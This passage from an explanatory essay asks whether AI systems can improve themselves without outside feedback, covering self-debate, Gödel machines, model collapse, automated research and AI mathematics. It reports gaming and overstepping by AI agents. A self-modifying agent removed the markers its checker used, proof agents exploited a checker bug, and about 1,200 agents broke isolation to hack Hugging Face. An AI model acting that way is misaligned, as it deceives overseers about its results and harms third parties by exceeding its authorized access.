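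The AI judge also estimated how many different voices each text contained. The researchers tested it on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the real numbers, and it assigned 82 percent of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69 percent in debates with four. The judge is fairly good at finding real speakers, but nobody can check in the same way whether the voices in a model's reasoning are distinct.

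Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether the conversational style improves reasoning by changing a model's internal activity. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they identified a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!" They then strengthened or weakened this pattern as the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while weakening it reduced accuracy to 23.8 percent.

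This is good evidence that the pattern affects reasoning, because the researchers changed it deliberately. It is weaker evidence that debate caused the improvement, because the model also checked its results and abandoned bad approaches more often, and a person working alone can do both without imagining anyone else. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns gave a much smaller advantage, about 4 percentage points over strengthening patterns unrelated to conversation.

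A training experiment adds some support. Kim, Lai and colleagues first taught small models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that reached the right answers, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. After 150 rounds of puzzle training, a version of Meta's Llama model that had imitated dialogues was right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for one that had imitated monologues. With a different model, however, a version that had imitated neither dialogues nor monologues eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

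None of these experiments measured whether the simulated voices make independent errors. The voices all come from the same model, so they share its knowledge and misconceptions. If the model has learned the wrong boiling point for a chemical, a skeptical voice may check the arithmetic and still accept the number. The puzzles suit internal criticism because the model can recognize a wrong total immediately. A simulated debate is a good way to use what a model already knows, and may lead it to try several methods, but it can't replace an outside check on what the model has learned. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the model contains a simulated group or is one mind imagining a group.

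### Making copies differ

Human organizations gain from numbers in two ways, according to Genewein and colleagues. Working in parallel lets a group do more than one person can, and specialization lets people combine abilities that no uniform group has. Copies clearly offer the first advantage. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a uniform group of language models can get the second, perhaps by starting with different instructions. Copies may at least be easier to coordinate than people, because a central coordinator could communicate directly with all of them.

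The easiest way to make copies differ is to give them different instructions. Instructions can steer a model toward its less common ideas, but they don't give it new knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, or to guess what most models would write and do something else. The most common idea fell from 48 percent of classifiable responses to about 35 percent, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change small enough to be due to chance.

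Giving copies different tasks can make them differ more, if each copy keeps what it learns. A copy that has spent a month repairing one program will know things about it that the others don't. Different tools and data could separate the copies further. If one runs chemical experiments while another studies patient records, each will have evidence that could expose the other's mistakes. But both may still interpret that evidence in the same way, because they had the same training.

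Training copies on different material would change this more deeply, but it costs more and may still not be enough. Kohli's nine models came from separate training programs at seven companies, and their errors were still strongly correlated. Mixing models also helped little in Kim, Gu and colleagues' small test of 13 mixed teams. Those with a coordinator averaged 12.6 percentage points below uniform teams of the stronger model, while those that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. The models had learned from much the same human writing with similar methods, so the test doesn't show whether a model trained very differently would contribute more.

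Copies that immediately share everything they learn will also share their mistakes and become alike again. To prevent this, a company could keep groups of copies apart for a while before letting them compare results, as Derex and Boyd did with their pairs of players.

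## Can a mind correct and improve itself without outside feedback?

Copies of one model that compare their work can catch random errors, but they can't catch a mistake they all learned or give one another new information from the outside world. How much could a mind, whether one program or a million copies, still improve if it received nothing more from outside?

Information theory sets one limit. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data contain about the world. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips, its true chance of heads could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent, and a century of thought about those ten flips won't narrow the range. A mind could simulate another thousand flips, but it would first have to choose the simulated coin's bias, so the results would only reflect its own guess.

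The theorem doesn't account for the effort of calculation, so a mind may still have a lot of room to improve without new data. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, was prime. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it wasn't, but he couldn't find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, in 1903, after what he said were three years of Sundays. Cole needed no new data, because the factors follow from the number itself. A lone mind could make this kind of progress wherever what it already knows implies an answer it hasn't worked out.

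Science is harder, because much of what scientists want to know doesn't follow from what they already have. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern AI model on a vast amount of text containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. It might conceivably invent missing concepts such as universal gravitation, but it couldn't supply the centuries of measurements it would also lack.

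### Proving that a change is an improvement

A mind that redesigns itself has to know whether the new version is better. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would find out by proof alone. His Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, works in four steps:

1. The machine holds a description, in formal logic, of its hardware, its own program, its environment and the goal it pursues.
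2. Part of the program searches for proofs that follow from this description.
3. It looks for a proof that a particular rewrite of the program would serve the goal better than leaving the program alone and continuing to search.
4. When it finds one, it makes the change. The new version then continues, possibly with a different method of searching.

The comparison in step 3 covers everything the old version might have found later, so the machine never accepts a change if it would do better to wait. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that invent algorithms, says that nobody could build a feasible version until capable language models arrived, and the best-known such system doesn't use proofs. Genewein and colleagues point out that a Gödel machine needs complete knowledge of itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems also limit it, because some rewrites may improve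 it even though it can't prove that they do.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a more specific problem. Suppose a machine designs a successor that acts only after proving that an action is safe. The designer would like to reason that whatever the successor proves is true, so its actions will be safe. If both machines use the same logical system, that system would have to prove, for any statement P, that if the system proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that it can do so only when it can already prove P. The argument relies on Gödel's second theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

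1. Suppose the system proves "if the system proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can now conclude that the original system doesn't prove P.
3. If the original system doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" to it causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false thus leads to a contradiction, so the original system proves P.

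If P is "0 = 1", a designer that could prove that all its successor's theorems are true could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make its logic worthless.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A designer can get around it by giving its successor a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic is weaker than the last. The designer can also check every proof the successor produces, so that it doesn't have to trust the successor's reasoning in general. That might work well for a few important decisions, but a designer that has to approve everything gains less from a faster successor.

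Löb's theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound, but it does not rule out self-improvement. People have never proved their own reasoning sound, and they still train students who surpass them. They judge the students by results, and a machine could judge its successor the same way if it had something to test the successor on.

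### When the rules decide who is right

Chess provides such a test for a program. When AlphaZero plays itself, its network learns from the result of each game and from the moves its search preferred. If the network wrongly rates some type of position as winning, AlphaZero will keep losing from there until that estimate changes. David Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaZero, reported in 2018 that it played 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours of training.

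AlphaZero doesn't get around the information limit. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, just as 2⁶⁷ − 1 determines its factors, and the program uses computing power to find good approximations. The rules also let it score every finished game correctly with almost no computation, and the network can't change the result.

A model that writes essays and grades them itself has no such protection, and might learn to write whatever it tends to overrate. Work in mathematics and coding can also be checked quickly, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that feedback in fields such as biology may be slower, noisier and more expensive.

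### Finding answers and recognizing them

Cole's factors took him years to find, but anyone can check them with one long multiplication. If a model is similarly better at recognizing good answers than at producing them, it can improve by generating many answers, keeping those it judges best and training on them. Yuda Song and colleagues measured this gap between judging and producing answers in *Mind the Gap* (2024). The gap tended to grow with the computing power used to train the model, but it nearly vanished on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know when a king died can't recognize the right date either.

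Early language models were often bad at judging their own work. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89 percent after a second review. Some earlier experiments had found that self-correction worked, but they had used the right answers to tell the model when to stop revising.

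Simple arithmetic explains how a review can do harm. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

accuracy after one review = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a model's review of its own answers fixes 30 percent of the wrong ones (f) and spoils 5 percent of the right ones (s). A model that starts at 60 percent accuracy improves to 69 percent, but one that starts at 90 percent falls to 88.5 percent. If either model keeps reviewing its answers and these rates stay the same, its accuracy approaches f/(f + s), or about 86 percent. An outside check that identifies the right answers reduces s to zero, so further reviews can't lower accuracy.

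GPT-4 is long out of date. Newer reasoning models, such as those that began to debate with themselves when rewarded for right answers, can often correct themselves on a new problem without help. But they learned to do this from outside feedback, much as a student learns to check her own algebra by having thousands of exercises marked.

### A model that sets its own exercises

People usually choose the problems for this training. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model choose its own. It wrote short programs and turned them into three kinds of exercise: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would give a certain output, and writing a program that matched several examples. Running the programs in Python showed whether each answer was right.

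The model also earned a reward for setting useful exercises. Zhao and colleagues had it attempt each exercise several times and set the reward at 1 minus the share of successful attempts. An exercise that the model solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75. An exercise that it always or never solved earned nothing, because the model had nothing to learn from it. They supplied only one example, a program that returns its input.

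A version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests. It also improved from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics tests, although it had practiced no mathematics problems. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people chose.

Zero data here means no data beyond what the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and much of the improvement may have come from using that knowledge better. With Meta's Llama model, the self-made exercises raised the average score by 3.2 points, while human-chosen problems raised it by 4.5. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a related Qwen model with rewards assigned at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 points,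 compared with about 29 when they rewarded right answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out abilities that the model already had.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system that gives up Schmidhuber's proofs is the one that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built from coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them read, edit and run programs. Since this software is itself a program, an agent can edit it. Each round goes as follows:

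1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those that have scored well and have few descendants so far.
2. The agent studies records of its own performance on programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it did worse than its parent.

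After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. These changes still helped when Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with a newer one. The evolved agent then solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the original agent.

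Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent designed all the changes, scores rose early but soon leveled off. The improved agents were evidently better at making further improvements, which is what recursive self-improvement requires. In another version, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest agent. It did worse because one bad change made every later improvement harder. The best agent in the full system had ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only the current best would not have produced it. This resembles Derex and Boyd's result with partly connected groups, except that the variety came from one model's abandoned attempts.

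The whole process depended on outside feedback. People had written the programming tasks and their tests, and the system could not change how it chose agents. It could not change the language model either, so the agents were finding better ways to use a fixed model. Later systems loosen some of these limits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, judges an agent by how well its descendants do. Hyperagents, another successor, can also edit the procedure they use to make changes.

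In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect such claims. A program that edits its own code may be able to interfere with its own test in this way, whereas a chess player can't change the rules of chess.

### Learning from one's own output

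A model that trains on its own output without any test can gradually lose what it knew. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The simplest case starts with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². A program draws 100 numbers from it, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. The expected variance changes in each round as follows:

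1. The squared distances of n numbers from the true mean μ add up to nσ² on average.
2. The program doesn't know μ, so it uses the average of its sample. That average lies closer to the sample than μ does, which reduces the expected total by σ², to (n − 1)σ².
3. Dividing by n gives the expected variance of the fitted curve:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1 percent a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 37 percent of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰). A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and in a typical run only about 13 percent remains. The center also drifts, usually by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Rare values disappear first, because a sample of 100 will often contain none of them, and a curve fitted without them makes them even rarer in the next round.

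Shumailov and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by its previous version. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept 10 percent of the original data in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues took this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that developers don't throw away all human writing whenever they train a new model, so new text adds to the old. In a simple linear model, they compared replacing the data in each round with keeping everything. If the error of the first model is 1 unit, the later errors are at most:

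| Model | Replacing the data | Keeping all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 1.63 |

When the data accumulate, the 10th batch makes up only a tenth of the total, so its errors count for a tenth as much. Squared errors then add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that keeping the original data prevented collapse in language models and image generators.

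This is a good answer to the claim that AI must degrade as its own text fills the internet. But the errors in the last column still rise slightly, so keeping the data limits the damage without improving the model. Absolute Zero's model improved on its own output because its wrong answers could be identified by running Python. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a model could also produce better text than usual by thinking longer, and that the next model could learn from that text, as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. That works only if thinking longer produces better answers, which someone or something has to check.

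### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of fast, reliable feedback, which they call the evaluation problem, is one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. A test measures only what its designers thought of, so a system under strong pressure to score well will eventually find a way to raise its score that they didn't anticipate. After that, a higher score no longer means a better system. Tests are already becoming too easy for AI models faster than people can write new ones.

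Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. An automatic proof checker, which should have been nearly as reliable as the rules of chess, judged their work. But one agent discovered a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheating, though Paglieri and colleagues think the right institutions could have given them that power. The experiment gives some support to the old argument that people need others to criticize them, since agents in the same group disagreed about whether to cheat, but it also shows that critics need someone to report to.

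A more serious case occurred outside any simulation. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on computer security tests, set up a message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information.

Even without cheating, a system can mistake luck for progress if it tests enough ideas. Suppose a program tries 150 equally good methods, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average, so the winning method will look like an improvement when it isn't one. A fresh test of the winner would reveal this, but if the program reuses that test often enough, the error will return.

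Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to get better tests. Developers could automate test writing, for instance by having AI systems set problems for one another, or they could judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Automation might produce many narrow tests that miss general ability. Open-ended goals are harder to exhaust, but a discovery may take months to confirm, which would slow each round of improvement.

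### Two tests of AI researchers

Two experiments from 2026 show how much feedback matters in AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data a model receives have changed. The agents, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to write a paper on each. The original papers' human authors then reviewed the results.

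Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments. After a few methods failed, one agent concluded that no method could work, which its reviewer called a huge leap.

Each agent could send drafts to another AI agent that saw only the finished paper. Over many rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. So a system can recognize that its work is poor without knowing how to improve it. The AI reviewer may not have been a good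 judge, though. It saw only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same model for research with a clear measure of success. The agents had to retrain small language models to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or agreeing with whatever a user believes. Five agents at a time worked on each fault. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and received a score. They could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

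The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods also worked on a test they had not known about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had also contributed ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic, where two of the study's three researchers work or hold fellowships, reports that the best AI method against deception closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

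| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question | Improve scores on set tests |
| Feedback during the work | Written AI reviews of drafts | A score after each training run |
| Human standard | Papers that took months | Ideas developed in up to eight hours |
| Result | Human authors rejected both papers | AI beat the best human idea on all seven faults compared |

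Since both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, a difference between models can't explain the results. The difference in feedback probably explains a good deal, but the human baselines were also very different. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored methods. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, a problem that a second attempt might have solved. Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison.

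Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The project's leaders also say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same weaknesses, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But neither experiment tested the most capable systems available by October 2026.

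Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and found no difference. This is evidence against the view that a mind needs outside perspectives, at least for this kind of task. However, all the agents had read a survey of earlier research, most of it by people. On one fault, removing the survey reduced the improvement from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the possible gain, and preventing the agents from reading one another's results reduced it from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each comparison rests on single runs, so these results are only suggestive evidence for collective improvement.

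Measurable tasks also gave the agents an incentive to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. None of the methods they reported as best came from these attempts, but they warn that an AI that pursued high scores more strongly might do more to hide what it was doing.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score for good behavior to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is fairly close to an AI improving its own successor, though it improved only behavior that people had already decided how to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers on a problem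 with a numerical score.

Where no such measure exists, mistakes can go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems may produce safety research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems can detect. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers rated the agents' papers poorly, but the papers might have passed if the reviewers had shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues accept that their own method has a similar limit, since their agents have no test to improve against when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have written one.

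## Have machines given people ideas they would not have reached?

If AI systems share people's blind spots, they can't point them out, but a different kind of mind might. The strongest version of this idea is that humanity will eventually stop advancing without such a mind. Enhanced humans might someday provide one, but so far the only evidence comes from machines.

A machine's idea counts as evidence only if people had not already found it, can understand it well enough to tell where else it applies, and go on to build on it. An idea that meets these conditions shows that the machine was useful. To show that people needed the machine, we would also have to establish that they would have stayed stuck without it, which is much harder.

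### Go and chess

Board games are a good place to look because AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did not learn their strategies from people. Go is also so old that players had long since found the easy ideas. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and within a few years professionals were practicing with programs much stronger than they were.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured how human play changed in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the estimates were 47 and 50 percent, for example, the player's move was 3 percentage points worse than the program's. The comparison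 took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for each human move.

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also more often played moves that no professional in the data had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. A well-known example is invading the corner early. Teachers used to warn students against this because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. The programs did so and won, and professionals now do it too.

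Some of this improvement may come from copying. A player who memorizes a program's favorite moves will get a better score from a similar program, even without understanding why the moves are good. But memorized moves only help for a while, because Go games soon reach positions that nobody has studied. There is also no comparison group, since professionals everywhere got access to the programs at about the same time.

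An experiment with chess tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters:

1. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the moves it chose from those it considered and rejected. Each pattern was a possible chess concept.
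2. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.
3. They tried to teach each concept to a weaker neural network by showing it examples, and dropped the concepts it couldn't learn.
4. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions.

All four grandmasters improved, but four is a very small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. The third step also favored concepts that are easy to teach, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but there may be others that no grandmaster could learn.

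### Open problems in mathematics

Unlike AlphaZero, language models start from an enormous amount of human writing. Unsolved mathematical problems are a fairly strict test for them, since nobody has published an answer that a model could have memorized.

The clearest case of a machine finding an idea that people had not found concerns a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles with one-unit sides that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and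 that related techniques led to solutions of other important problems within days. The proof was 18 pages long, short enough for experts to read and understand.

Later announcements were harder to judge. On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results from a model named Astra. They came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lean also doesn't check where a proof's ideas came from. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

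Companies also tend to announce successes without saying how often their models failed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, addressed this with a fixed test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still unsolved, all with solutions that would merit publication in a high-level journal. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

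One of the five is about sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. Doubling produces such sets, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts, and those two cost $405 and $1,384.

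By October 29, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Solving a quarter of a list of difficult problems in about two months is very fast for mathematics. Epoch AI accepts solutions from its own tests only after a program confirms that they prove exactly the right statement. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts also have Lean versions that outsiders can check. The others depend on human readers, who can't referee hundreds of papers in a few weeks.

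### A proof that nobody understands yet

The most famous result so far concerns the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard formula. Among the first trillion whole numbers, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by about 38,000. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper explaining them.

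The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Using several checkers is therefore a much better test than using several copies of one AI model, which tend to make the same errors.

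People can check a proof without learning from it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. That may change soon, because Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. Until mathematicians can explain how the proof works, they have learned a very important fact from it but not an idea they can build on.

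It is also uncertain how much of the idea was Claude's. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge steered the work toward the right setting and Claude supplied the surprising step. Alpöge is best placed to know, but he works for the company that makes Claude, and its shares had begun trading that week.

People might also have found a proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared his own 900-page draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He released it on the day of the announcement. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, says the draft still has gaps, and earlier attempts on the problem have failed at such gaps. If mathematicians can close them, Claude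 will have reached the result only slightly before a person working without AI.

### The enzyme dispute

Biologists have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, and a discovery that looks new may already be in somebody's unpublished notes. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, also first attracted attention as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA.

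In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why a language model might notice what search programs and human experts miss. An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features its designers chose beforehand, so it overlooks anything they didn't expect. A human expert can notice other oddities but can't read billions of sequences. A model might be able to notice such oddities while reading as many sequences as a program can.

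Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not published their findings but had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. Mestre said they had identified the repeats and the accompanying protein more than a year earlier. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

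Outsiders can't tell whether Claude made the discovery independently or learned it from Mestre without seeing what Claude was trained on, but the answer may not matter here. If Mestre's account of his own research is right, people had already made the discovery, so Claude either added a multiple discovery of the kind Merton counted or repeated what it had learned from a person. The search could still be useful, because Anthropic says that similar analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Its value is unclear because nobody has yet worked out what the enzyme system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes an outside geneticist, Aaron Engelhart, who calls the results interesting but preliminary.

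### Better ideas that are more alike

AI may improve each person's ideas while making different people's ideas more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some writers worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers who didn't know which writers had used AI rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored about 8 percent higher for novelty than stories by those who worked alone, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories by writers with access to AI were also more similar to one another.

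The experiment probably exaggerates the problem a little, because every writer got ideas from the same model and couldn't give it instructions. Using different models might not help much, though, since they often give similar answers to the same open question.

Science shows signs of the same pattern. In Hao, Xu and colleagues' study of scientific papers, research that used AI covered a slightly narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work about 22 percent less. This is probably because AI works best where there is already a lot of data, which draws scientists toward established questions. If so, they would be less likely to find what everyone has overlooked.

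These findings are compatible with the study of Go, in which AI made human play more novel, because the studies measured different things. Shin and colleagues compared players with those who came before them, while Doshi and Hauser compared writers with one another. If Go players all adopted the same new opening, their moves would be new in history but very similar to each other. An idea from outside helps everyone once, but if everyone then relies on the same source, they will need another outsider to correct its mistakes.

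Competition from AI may also discourage people from sharing ideas. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that even a rumor about someone's project can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve the problem first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. If they do, both people and future AI models will have fewer ideas to learn from.

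### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt that language models can offer a truly outside perspective. People who write about the world have already decided which things to name and which to group together, and a model that learns from their writing learns those decisions too.

The history of heat shows how training only on existing writing might hold a model back. In the early eighteenth century, most scholars did not clearly distinguish heat from temperature. Joseph Black separated them around 1760, when he noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer. A model trained only on earlier books would have learned to treat the two as the same, and more of those books would have reinforced the error. It would probably have needed measurements of melting ice to discover the difference.

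AlphaZero shows that a machine can develop its own concepts from experience, because it formed useful chess concepts without learning from any human games. But people had already defined its world as 64 squares, six kinds of pieces and a clear winner, while Black had to decide for himself what was worth measuring.

Language models also no longer learn only from descriptions, since they now run programs, test proofs and read raw data. Yoon and colleagues trace Claude's discovery to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, so Claude seems to have reacted to the sequence itself. This is only modest evidence against the barrier, because biologists already had the concept of a DNA repeat.

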